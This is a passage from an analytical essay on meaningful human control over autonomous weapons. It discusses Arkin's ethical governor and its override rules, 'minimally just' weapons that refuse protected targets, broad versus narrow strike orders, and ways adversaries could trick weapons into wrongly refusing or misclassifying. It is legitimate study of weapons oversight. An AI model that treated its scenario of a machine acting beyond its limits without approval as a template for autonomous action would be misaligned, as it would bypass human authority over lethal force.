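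Heller adds that people also used earlier weapons without choosing the particular target. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range once a helicopter has dropped it on a sonar contact. The CAPTOR mine, used during the Cold War, distinguished friendly from enemy vessels by their sound and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came close enough. Infantry have long fired into areas where they only suspected an enemy, to make him move or shoot back. If respect for the enemy requires a separate human decision about each person killed, armies were failing to show it long before autonomous weapons became a concern.

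His strongest criticism is of the claim that killing by machine offends dignity. The people under a bomber at 25,000 feet are as nameless to its crew as the people an autonomous weapon kills. A victim of a long-range strike cannot tell whether a person or a program aimed the missile. In a firefight, most soldiers are trying to survive, not contemplating the value of a life. Some drone crews don't contemplate it even when they have time to, and one pilot compared killing people to squashing ants. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, is on the other side of the debate but concedes part of this. He writes that the strongest version of the objection from respect requires us to see the robot itself as doing the killing. If the weapon is only the means by which the person who deploys it kills, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention.

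For Heller, the remaining question is how many people die. A rule that requires human decisions on principle would require them even if they led to more civilian deaths, and he thinks they often will. Fatigue, fear, anger and many cognitive biases distort soldiers' judgment, and he finds little evidence that training removes them. In his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. In his later reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025), he puts the burden of showing this on the state. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

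Heller can challenge Smith's lower limit while agreeing that a silent watcher does not decide on the attack. He can say that this makes no difference because somebody else decided earlier. The dispute is then about whether a decision about a class of targets can substitute for a decision about this particular target.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) doubt that programming a system whose exact targets nobody can foresee is the same as making the decision to kill in the moment. They consider torpedoes and mines poor precedents, because the weapons that worry critics will identify targets from a far broader set of characteristics and with much more autonomy. A soldier who fires into a treeline may not know who is there, but she understands what it is to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. Schwarz and Renic also say their case does not depend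 on humans being good. They argue that the laws of war were made by and for fallible people, and that a machine does not take on the role those laws assume just by scoring well on a technical measure of compliance.

Heller replies that they never explain why any of this would reduce suffering. If errors kill fewer civilians, he asks, why would it matter to a dead civilian whether a person or a machine made them? This is a fair question for someone who claims that human decisions make war more humane, but less fair for someone who thinks that killing without a human decision wrongs the victim however many people die. Heller admitted in 2023 that no one can rebut this second view, only accept or reject its premises. Still, his examples mean that anyone who accepts those premises has to say whether barrage fire was always wrong too.

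In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the lawyer Marta Bo (2025) attacks the comparison itself. She argues that armies mostly plan to combine people and machines, so both usually contribute to an error. For example, an engineer labels the training data badly, the software then puts a civilian on a list, and an officer approves the list in a hurry. She asks what error rate would make a weapon unlawful, and how anyone could compare the machine's rate with the human one when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller replies that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that there are extensive figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. Those figures are of limited help, because a soldier can hit what she aims at and still have picked the wrong person.

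Heller accepts that teams of people and machines deserve study and that people often trust machines too much. He replies that this trust does harm only when the machine is wrong. When it is right, the danger is that a person will overrule it for no good reason. He therefore wants people in the loop only where the weapon cannot be trusted. The advice is sensible for choosing between weapons but of little use to an operator at her screen. A weapon that is right 98 times in 100 may well deserve trust overall, but she still has to find the two mistakes. Whether she improves on the machine depends on how many of its mistakes she catches and how many good attacks she wrongly stops.

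### The watcher who would step in

Heller objects to human decisions because of what people are like. Another objection accepts that people should be in control but holds that they can be without making a decision each time. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this *virtual control* and illustrates it with a cowhand riding alongside a herd. The cowhand leaves the cattle alone while they keep to the trail and drives back any that wander off. On a good day he may not turn a single animal, but it would be strange to say that he has no control over where the herd goes, because he would not let it go anywhere else.

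This is a serious problem for Smith's lower limit. An operator who would stop every wrongful attack, and who stays silent only because she would have ordered the attacks herself, closely resembles the cowhand. She also appears to pass the tracking test, since the attacks would change if her reasons did. If virtual control is real control, a veto can provide it, and requiring a button press for every attack adds only a formality.

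The United States Navy has used a similar arrangement, called *command by negation*, for decades. The officer in charge of a group of ships delegates a task such as air defence to a subordinate, who acts on his own initiative and keeps his superior informed. The superior intervenes only to countermand him. Similarly, a captain can report what he is about to do "unless otherwise directed", abbreviated UNODIR, and do it if he hears nothing. People still regard the superior officers as being in control of their ships.

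The usual reply is that in the naval case a human being, the captain, has already looked at this contact and chosen to act. The admiral's silence lets that decision stand, whereas an operator's silence may be the only human contribution. This reply is sound but limited. To test it, suppose the captain has put the ship's defences on automatic and gone to look at a chart. The ship fires while both he and the admiral are silent. The chain of command is intact, but nobody has decided on this particular target, so the precedent no longer helps the defender of the veto rule. He has to rely instead on the captain's earlier decision to switch the defences on, as Heller would.

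The naval example does not answer Pettit, however, because his cowhand seems to be in control without any human subordinates. A better response is that the cowhand is in control only if he can see the cattle leave the trail, recognise that they are going the wrong way, and head them off in time. Pettit includes a similar condition when he applies virtual control to self-interest. He supposes that people mostly act from habit and custom, and that self-interest takes over when something sets off an alarm, so self-interest is not in control if the alarm doesn't work.

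An operator also has a harder task than the cowhand. He can let a cow stray for a minute before fetching it back, and he learns from each stray where the herd tends to drift. She has to act before the first mistake, because she can't undo a death. If she is watching six weapons and one gives her ten seconds' warning, virtual control requires her to be looking at that weapon during those ten seconds and to see at once what is wrong.

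An operator who has let 200 attacks in a row go ahead may have checked each of them and found nothing wrong, or she may have stopped looking after the first dozen. If all 200 targets were lawful, her record would be the same in both cases, and the concept of control cannot settle which happened. To find out, researchers would have to put people in front of an operator's screen, mix in some targets they ought to refuse, and count how many they stop.

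## Why the human decision may be refused

In armed forces, one person's order to attack is rarely final. A superior can cancel it, and the soldier who receives it must refuse if it is plainly unlawful. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) quotes a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet, according to which service members "are bound to obey only lawful orders". A legal adviser usually has less power, since a commander can hear the objection and go ahead anyway. A second officer may have more power. In an American missile launch centre, for example, two officers must turn their keys together, so neither can launch alone. Newer systems can keep this kind of check. *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, describes a trial by Australia, Britain and the United States in which a uniformed "AI officer" reviewed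 the information before a drone carried out a simulated strike.

Few people would say a lieutenant has lost control of her platoon because her sergeant would refuse to shoot prisoners. Smith applies the same reasoning to machines in setting the upper limit on human control. The comparison isn't exact, because the lieutenant can argue with the sergeant but not with a lock on a weapon, and a court martial can later ask the sergeant why he refused.

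### What existing devices block

Smith mentions gun locks, launch codes and geofences, which are mapped areas where a device will not operate and which might one day keep weapons from striking hospitals or friendly units. Warships have carried a simpler device for generations. A ship's gun can turn far enough to point at the ship's own mast or deck, so a firing cut-out breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrel points that way, even if the gunner squeezes the trigger. The gunner can clear the block by turning the gun elsewhere. Technicians redraw the blocked zone when it needs changing, and they don't do it during a fight.

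A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks arming, so a thief, a rogue crew or an ally who has the weapon cannot set off a nuclear explosion. The people guarding the weapon do not hold the code. Higher command sends them the code after the president authorises the weapon's use, and they then unlock the weapon themselves.

The cut-out responds to the direction of the gun and the link responds to a code, but neither uses information about who is at the target. A device that blocks unlawful attacks would need that information and some version of the law.

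### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to build one in the late 2000s. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a survey, generally credits him and his colleagues with the first working example of a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics. (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) also describes a later governor that monitors conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers.) Arkin took the name "governor" from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. His version sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. When the software proposes an attack, the governor runs through four steps:

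1. **Identification.** The sensors classify the target, for example as a combatant, and attach a degree of certainty. If this falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot holds fire.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the situation with a list of forbidden attacks, drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules. One entry forbids attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. A single match blocks the attack.
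3. **Obligations.** At least one mission rule must require the attack, such as a rule that the robot must engage enemy convoys. If none does, the robot holds fire.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that will destroy the target with the least other damage. It then checks the expected damage against a table of how much is tolerable for a target of that importance.

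If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the obligations, an attack passes the middle two steps only if ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) is true. If a programmer forgets a prohibition, the robot may attack a hospital, whereas forgetting an obligation only makes it fail to attack a target.

Arkin's team ran the governor on a simulated drone. One scenario copied an incident from 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the fighters and its software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another scenario, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would damage either building and found one that spared both, though a bomb released there might kill the people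 in the taxi. It permitted the attack because the table allowed a little collateral damage for that convoy. The team had made up the figures in the table for the demonstration.

Every later step depends on the first, in which the robot classifies people. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that it does this correctly when fighters wear no uniforms, which is hard enough for humans. The simulation does not answer this question because the team assumed the classification would be correct.

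The third step also has a drawback. Requiring an obligation makes the robot more restrained than the law, which lets soldiers attack any lawful target, but once an obligation applies, the robot has to fire unless somebody stops it. Shany and Shereshevsky value the freedom to spare a lawful target, and this design leaves that freedom entirely to whoever is watching.

The operator may override the governor in both directions, on very different terms:

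| Governor's setting | Operator's action | Result | What the override takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | No attack | |
| Hold fire | Override | Weapon can fire | Two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and a superior, after the operator has read and ticked off each violated rule; higher authorities receive an automatic report |
| Fire | None | Attack | |
| Fire | Override | No attack | One operator, immediately |

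Arkin and colleagues kept the power to force a shot because the just war philosopher Michael Walzer accepted that a leader facing imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. But they also wrote that it "may be wise to omit it entirely", so that the system could err only by not firing.

They also combined the two settings with an exclusive "or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has set. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose an operator stops an attack that the governor permits, and then a bus drives into view and the governor switches to holding fire. The override is still on, so it reverses that setting too, and the weapon can fire. Separate controls would avoid the problem, and Arkin described two separate overrides to Communications of the ACM, comparing the one that stops an attack to a big red button.

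The governor has a more basic limitation for Smith's purposes, because Arkin designed it to block only a robot's proposals. When a person takes direct control of the weapon, the system warns her of any rule she is about to break, then lets her fire with a second pull of the trigger.

### Weapons that hold fire

An Australian proposal is closer to Smith's machine veto. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) ask why a missile that can already recognise its target could not also recognise a red cross and abort the strike. They call Arkin's project "maximally just" because it tries to work out everything that is permissible, and they doubt that anyone can program proportionality reliably. Their "minimally just" weapon has a short, fixed list of things it must not hit: protected symbols, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or out of the fight. A human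 chooses the target, but if the weapon detects something on the list that the planners did not expect, it overrides the order and follows a failsafe instruction.

Because of the word "unexpected", a commander can attack a building that displays a false red cross once she has established that the cross is false. The same word means that the design protects people mainly from a commander's ignorance, since the weapon will not stop one who knows the building is a working hospital and lists it as the target anyway.

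Ignorance may be the larger problem, at least in armies that try to obey the law. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which such forces harmed civilians. In the vast majority, someone had missed signs that civilians were present or had mistaken them for fighters. American forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition struck several hospitals in Yemen, although the hospitals had reported their positions and were on no-strike lists.

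A machine would not necessarily have done better. As Devitt and colleagues note, a pilot looking through an infrared sensor may not be able to make out a coloured emblem, and a classifier using the same sensor has the same problem. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a software-readable sign that works across several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to discourage fakes. Most civilians have no emblem, so even a perfect emblem detector would not protect a family in a farmhouse.

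Tests of the minimal design have been limited. Two Australian companies trained a classifier to find signs of surrender in video, and Devitt and colleagues show it picking out a man with a white flag and two people with their hands up, away from a rifle. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often the classifier fails. Athena AI, a commercial Australian system, identifies civilians and protected objects for a human operator. Its maker told Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that government scientists had assessed it in a targeting exercise during which civilians and protected people changed roles. But Athena only advises the operator, who can ignore it. No armed force is known to have fielded either Arkin's governor or a minimally just weapon.

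### Does praising human control get in the way?

Smith suspected that this reluctance had something to do with how people talk about control. If humans are the best judges of when to kill, a device that restricts them looks as suspect as one that replaces them. He saw the same attitude on the roads. Carmakers generally do not fit speed limiters or alcohol locks, though these could save many lives and would rarely cause a death by failing. When states amended one of the road traffic treaties to accommodate automated driving, they treated drivers as in control if they could override or switch off the car's systems, including systems meant to keep them safe. (The amendment exempts systems that meet international vehicle regulations.)

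Smith's military example is the early Cold War. He quotes the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who says the US Air Force, and Strategic Air Command in particular, generally resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons because they "might make it more difficult to use the weapons" in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, alleged that the command later set the launch code for its missiles to 00000000, which would have made the lock pointless. The Air Force denies this, and Smith says only that the story would be the perfect example if it were true.

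Even without the zeros, the example fits his argument only loosely. The generals reasonably feared that a lock would fail at the worst moment, and they could have feared this without thinking their officers infallible. Their fear also came half a century before anyone campaigned for meaningful human control.

The campaigners have often welcomed devices that restrain soldiers. Smith's footnotes quote Sharkey asking for high-tech weapons with "greater humanitarian impact", and Peter Asaro, another member of ICRAC, arguing in 2012 that technology able to tell civilians from combatants better than people can should assist the soldier. Asaro's proposal stops short of giving the technology a veto, but it is not hostile to such devices. But Galliott and Scholz quote a 2017 letter in which Australian researchers urged their prime minister to oppose the weaponisation of AI, so that machines would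 not "determine who lives and dies". Read literally, this covers a missile that spares a hospital, since the missile has determined that the patients live. The researchers almost certainly did not mean that, but Smith was worried about this kind of careless wording, and a treaty could repeat it.

Crootof's "interpretive floor", a rule against weakening humanitarian protections, would prevent the mistake. It covers the duties to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. She imagines a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a pilot. The bomber gives more human control, but the munition may endanger fewer people on both sides. A definition of meaningful human control that forbade the munition would wrongly put control ahead of protecting people.

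Crootof would also reject a definition that puts *soldiers* at greater risk for the sake of human control. Her floor therefore doesn't settle what to do when blocking a soldier's weapon would protect civilians but endanger the soldier.

### When the refusal is wrong

Smith accepted that a device which fails to recognise a threat could leave a soldier unable to defend herself or anyone else. This matters more when there is no second chance, and a soldier whose rifle locks during an ambush may be dead before anyone investigates. Courts have accepted some risk of this kind elsewhere. In 2015 a court agreed with an Ontario truck driver that a compulsory speed limiter would endanger him in some situations, but still upheld the law requiring it.

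Enemies would try to make weapons refuse wrongly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and notes that an adversary might trick them into staying locked during one. The obvious trick against minimally just weapons is to paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, that planners can check suspicious crosses with the Red Cross, and that a weapon programmed to expect a false one will ignore it. They are less convincing on subtler tricks. One research team altered stop signs so that image-recognition software misread every one as a speed limit sign. Another team used software that first locates the sign in the scene, and it recognised the altered signs every time. The second result reassures Galliott and Scholz, but it covers only one kind of sign and one kind of attack.

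A veto also gives power to whoever writes it. In Arkin's scheme, one person drafts the rules of engagement and another translates them into code, and a mistake by either can stop a soldier from firing. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which proposes that researchers and affected communities should be able to veto military uses of research, presents this shift of power as the purpose of the veto. A soldier may object that although rules of engagement already bind her, she can break them and explain herself afterwards, and a lock removes that option. A state that buys its missiles abroad might also wonder who drew the geofence. Galliott and Scholz would publish the code and the training images, which would at least let buyers and outsiders see what the weapon will not hit.

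People may also stop checking if they expect the machine to catch their errors. With the minimal design, they may take the absence of a refusal as a sign that no civilians are present, when the weapon has only failed to find a red cross or a pair of raised hands. The evidence so far is thin. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed Australian trainee officers film clips of possible threats, such as a stranger approaching a soldier with either a rifle or a camera, and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had labels like those an AI system would produce, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference in these simple scenes. But the trainees could see for themselves what the stranger was carrying, and no label could stop them from firing, so the result is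 weak evidence of how people behave when a weapon can refuse to fire.

### Whether anyone should be able to override it

Suppose that commanders order 1,000 strikes. Ten would hit a protected site that nobody has noticed, and the other 990 are lawful. A device blocks nine of the ten, but it also mistakenly blocks 2% of the lawful strikes, or about 20. Even at this optimistic error rate, about 20 of its 29 refusals are wrong, because unnoticed protected sites are rare. Suppose also that careful reviewers would reverse 90% of the wrong refusals and, by mistake, a third of the right ones.

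| | Protected sites hit | Lawful strikes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 10 | 0 |
| Device without an override | 1 | 20 |
| Device with a careful override | 4 | 2 |
| Device that people always override | 10 | 0 |

The careful override restores 18 lawful strikes but also allows strikes on three protected sites. That looks worthwhile when the targets are missile launchers about to fire at a city, but not when they are depots. However, people who learn that two in three refusals are mistaken will be tempted to reverse them all, and the device would then achieve nothing.

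A veto without an override suits cases where no good reason to fire could ever arise. One example is the cut-out that stops a ship's gun from hitting the ship's own mast. Hospitals fit less well, because they can lose their legal protection if fighters attack from them and ignore a warning to stop. Another reason to leave out the override is that someone can misuse or steal it. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) proposes guns that would block wrongful shootings, and protecting them from hackers by putting the restrictions into hardware that nobody can change. That would also stop anyone from correcting an error in the restrictions. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives a diplomatic reason, since a limit on a weapon reassures an adversary only if the owner cannot remove it.

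Arkin's two-person override is a sensible compromise for a planned strike. The operator can override a refusal only together with her superior, and both have to read what they are about to violate. But this takes time, which a soldier under fire may not have. If she can override the device alone and at once, its refusal is only a warning, and she will ignore it when she is most certain. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an airliner in 1988 believing that it was attacking them, would probably have overridden a refusal. Devitt and colleagues report that most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen were made at short notice against unplanned targets, and that the 2015 strike in Afghanistan was meant to defend troops on the ground. The attacks where a refusal could save the most lives often leave no time for two people to review it.

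## When a broad order leaves the choice to the weapon

In the cases so far, a person picked a target and a machine could refuse to attack it. A person can also order an attack on everything in an area and rely on the machine to spare most of it. If the area holds thousands of objects and the machine spares all but three, the machine has in effect picked those three. Yet the attack still seems to meet Smith's condition, since a human ordered it and the machine only restricted it.

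Smith raised this problem against his own position. He wrote that a system that selectively restricts a human's attack is sometimes "functionally equivalent" to one that starts the attack itself.

### Excluding and selecting

Suppose a person orders an attack in a region containing the set of objects *R*, and the machine excludes the set *E*. The weapon may then attack *R* ∖ *E*, meaning everything in *R* that is not in *E*. A machine instructed to select *R* ∖ *E* would attack exactly the same objects. Conversely, if a weapon selects a set *S*, its owner can say that a human ordered an attack on all of *R* and that the weapon excluded *R* ∖ *S*. Unless something limits how large *R* can be, every autonomous weapon passes Smith's test once somebody has switched it on.

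Armies also select targets by excluding others. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how NATO staffs start with a pool of candidate targets and narrow it in stages until they approve some for attack. When an operator sets a category and a weapon then finds a member of it, Sari thinks it misleading to call the selection fully automated, because the operator did part of the narrowing.

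The equivalence holds only if the machine can classify every object. Suppose an area contains 20 tanks and 80 civilian cars, and the software identifies 90% of each group but cannot classify the rest. With enough ammunition, a weapon that attacks everything except recognised cars hits all 20 tanks and 8 cars. A weapon that attacks only recognised tanks hits 18 tanks and no cars. The first weapon better fits the description "restricts a human attack", but it is more dangerous.

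### Smith's two cases

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives called submunitions. A single attack can deliver hundreds or many thousands of them, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introduction to the 2008 treaty that bans these weapons. The treaty's definition, which the Parliament of Australia reproduces, excludes a more advanced kind that contains fewer than ten submunitions. Each of these must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

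Smith argues that the pilot who drops such a munition starts the attack and the submunitions then restrict it. The restriction is absolute because she could not make them strike more widely. He also imagines better versions. One would deactivate itself if it detected a person of small stature, another if it landed near a hospital marked on a map, and a third would explode only if a vehicle with certain characteristics passed by. Smith describes all three as restrictions, but the third works by selecting what to attack.

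He does not discuss the limits on number and weight, but the limit on number is important here. Nine submunitions that engage one object each can strike at most nine objects, and even if every sensor fails, there can be at most nine explosions. The treaty's drafters relied on this limit as well as the sensors to keep the attack small.

Smith's other case is the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous and independent" in *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) and advertises on its website that an army can launch one without knowing where the target is. In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, writes that the Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours with no operator controlling it. The current model can fly for up to nine hours, according to Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering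 Munition*, a vendor's page.

A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so it can hit only one radar. If twelve enemy radars lie within its search area, excluding everything else still leaves twelve candidates, and which one it hits depends on which are transmitting as it flies past. Smith thought one could describe the Harpy either as an automated attack or as the automated restriction of a human one, but the second description is strained because the crew that launched it did not choose which radar to hit.

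A radar signal also carries no information about who is standing next to the radar. IAI's smaller version can carry a camera-type seeker as well, and IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) lists "Man in the Loop" among its features, with the stated purpose of avoiding collateral damage.

### Telling a limit from a choice

One possible test is whether the order would still have been lawful if the weapon's sensors had failed. Suppose a pilot drops advanced submunitions on a column of tanks in an empty desert. If the sensors fail, she wastes ammunition but endangers only people she was entitled to attack, so the sensors only limit a decision she had already made. If she drops them on a motorway where tanks are driving among cars, her order is lawful only because she expects the sensors to pick out the tanks, so she leaves part of the decision to them.

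This test is too strict by itself. An attack with a guided bomb on a barracks beside a school may also be lawful only because the guidance works, yet the pilot has chosen the barracks. The test detects reliance on a machine, but people can rely on machines to carry out their choices as well as to make them. It also helps to ask what the person knew about the objects the weapon would strike. The pilot could have pointed to the barracks on a map before takeoff, whereas the Harpy's crew may not be able to point to any radar.

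How much choice an order leaves to the weapon depends on the number of possible targets as well as the number of strikes. A Harpy strikes at most one target, but it may have twelve to choose from. If a pilot sees nine tanks and fires nine submunitions at them, the weapon has almost nothing left to choose.

Time and area matter because they affect what a person can know. Article 36 (2016) argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable and so less under human control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change after launch. But surroundings differ in complexity, so a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a few streets. Cook asks whether a human has still selected a target if the weapon reaches it days or weeks after someone programmed it in. It seems fair to say yes if the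 target is the same, but the facts that made it worth attacking may no longer hold.

The person also has to know what the weapon will mistake for a target. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, calls the conditions under which a system applies force its "target profile". A profile based on the heat of a tank's engine might also match a bus, and an operator who knows only that the weapon "attacks tanks" would not expect this.

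Sari reaches a related conclusion from the legal duty to verify targets. He argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon will strike, so an operator who has named only a category of target cannot fulfil it when she switches the weapon on. He cites the International Committee of the Red Cross for the contrary view that she must verify targets before launch. If Sari is right about what the duty concerns, she could do so only when she already knows which objects the weapon will attack.

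### Cook's three factors and two invented orders

Cook combines several of these considerations. He would have lawyers assess a weapon on three factors:

- **Time.** How long might pass between the moment when nobody can abort or divert the weapon and the last moment when it could strike?
- **Geography.** How large is the area in which it may strike, and what kind of area is it?
- **Discernment.** How well does the weapon distinguish targets and their circumstances before it strikes?

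A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do well on the rest. An anti-personnel landmine does very badly on time, because it may stay active for decades, and on discernment, because it cannot tell a soldier from a child or a goat. Cook cites more than 23,000 deaths from mines in Afghanistan since 1979. A guided air-to-air missile does well because it flies for minutes and tracks a target that the crew designated. A planned American vessel that might hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact falls between the two, and Cook suggests it would do better with regular operator check-ins or a smaller patrol area.

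Two hypothetical orders show how the factors apply. A commander has munitions that search for rocket launchers. Their software recognises every launcher but mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a launcher. She twice gives the same order, to attack the launchers in a given area.

| | Narrow order | Broad order |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 4 km² of desert valley | 2,000 km² of farms and towns |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
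| Launchers present | 5, all seen on video just before launch | About 40, estimated from reports |
| Civilian vehicles present | 1 lorry, also seen | About 5,000, of which 2,000 arrive after launch |
| Munitions launched | 5 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for launchers, on average | 0.002 | 10 |

Under the broad order the software finds about 50 matches, of which 10 are civilian. If the munitions strike matches at random, about 4 of the 20 hit civilian vehicles. Under the narrow order there is a 1 in 500 chance that the same software mistakes the lorry for a launcher.

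Suppose the software fails completely and the munitions strike vehicles at random. Nearly all 20 would hit civilians under the broad order, while under the narrow order they would probably hit the lorry. But the commander knows the lorry is there, so before launch she can judge whether destroying five launchers justifies the risk to its driver. She cannot judge this for 5,000 vehicles she has never seen, many of which have not yet arrived. Her broad order resembles the attacks in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), where planners "do not stipulate specific times and places" for the use of force and leave sensors and algorithms to carry out the decision.

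Even with perfect software, the broad order would leave the weapons to select which 20 of the 40 launchers to attack. A munition that recognises only launchers would treat one parked in a school playground the same as one in an empty field. Under the narrow order, the commander has seen five launchers and sent five munitions, so the weapons have no such choice to make.

This also exposes a weakness in Cook's test. The broad order scores badly on time and geography, but his test allows discernment to make up for that. If the software mistook only one civilian vehicle in 50,000, the expected number of mistakes would fall from 10 to 0.1, and a lawyer using the test might decide that the weapon was now under meaningful human control. Yet the commander would know no more about the 40 launchers than she did before. Better software is a good reason to trust a weapon. It adds to the commander's control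 only to the extent that it helps her foresee what the weapon will hit. (Article 36 counts predictable and reliable technology among the elements of human control for this kind of reason.)

Most real orders would fall between these two, and none of the tests establishes when setting a limit counts as making a choice. Cook admits that his test leaves a large grey area that states could exploit. He replies that the laws of war are just as vague when they require commanders to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. Several draft rules would limit how long and over what area a weapon may operate. These limits are easier to check, but someone still has to decide how strict they should be.

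### Control exercised in advance

These tests assume that choosing a kind of target is worse than choosing a particular one. The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 blog post that does not state the Red Cross committee's own position, rejects that assumption, as Heller does. According to the post, an army deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon is choosing between a human decision made "live" and a decision process that a human specified earlier and put into software. Operators might still select individual targets, or might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave the rest to software. On this view, control is meaningful if people do whatever is necessary to keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent, which may not require anyone to watch.

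On this view, the broad order could be under meaningful human control if the software performed well enough. Article 36 calls such reasoning "an abrogation of human legal agency", because the law requires people to judge a specific target in the circumstances at the time. It also fears that legal reviews could become circular, because autonomous weapons could broaden the meaning of "an attack" and reviews that rely on the broader meaning would then approve them.

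The two sides largely agree about who did what. The programmer wrote the target profile without knowing the area, and the commander knew the area but not the vehicles. The ICRC post treats their contributions together as a human decision, which is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the weapon has a will of its own. But neither of them decided about the launcher in the playground. The post also suggests that people who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity should ask for human involvement as a separate requirement instead of calling it control. This would at least make their demand clear.

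A reader commenting on the post asked how programmers could control a machine that keeps learning. The reply was that developers would have to restrict in advance what the machine could learn. The reply left open whether each significant new behaviour would need another legal review.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Before a mission, the commander works through simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulations slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones until people can follow them. The directive then records, among other things, which missions the commander authorises, in what conditions, what risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for what.

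Considering scenarios in advance has an advantage over requiring an operator to approve each attack, since a commander with a week to think may decide better than an operator with ten seconds. Devitt could accept an attack that nobody considers at the time if it fits a scenario somebody considered earlier. Article 36 would not accept such an attack, because information about a place goes out of date.

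Devitt concedes that there is "a wealth of evidence" that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses change in ways nobody planned for. She answers that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it will not change its mind. This is a good argument for narrow directives, but it gives little support to an order under which 2,000 vehicles arrive after launch. Another problem with the comparison is that the people in the target area have not agreed to the attack the way a patient agrees to her own treatment.

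In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement. They start from mission command, the military practice in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to them. They want to extend it to machines, partly because an enemy can jam the link that direct control depends on. They think it may be impossible to predict everything a machine will do, so designers and officers would instead shape its constraints and preferences to match the commander's.

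Their example is a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The message to the commander fails to get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without her approval, which she gives afterwards.

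Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. In a weapon, the same design would let the machine relax a limit on what it may attack because it could not reach anyone, and later approval could not undo the deaths. Article 36 would reject any arrangement that lets a weapon go beyond the attack a person judged. Smith's position also needs a stricter default, under which a weapon does not attack if it reaches the limit of its orders and gets no answer.

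Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, argues that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life. In *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, she describes how developers choose the training data and design the screens, commanders restrict the area, the kinds of target and the time, and operators guide, watch and stop the weapon. She thinks operators may have the least control. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, she rejects Article 36's demand for a positive human action in each attack, which she says would cancel the advantage of autonomy. She would therefore accept an attack that no operator had approved if people had exercised enough judgment earlier.

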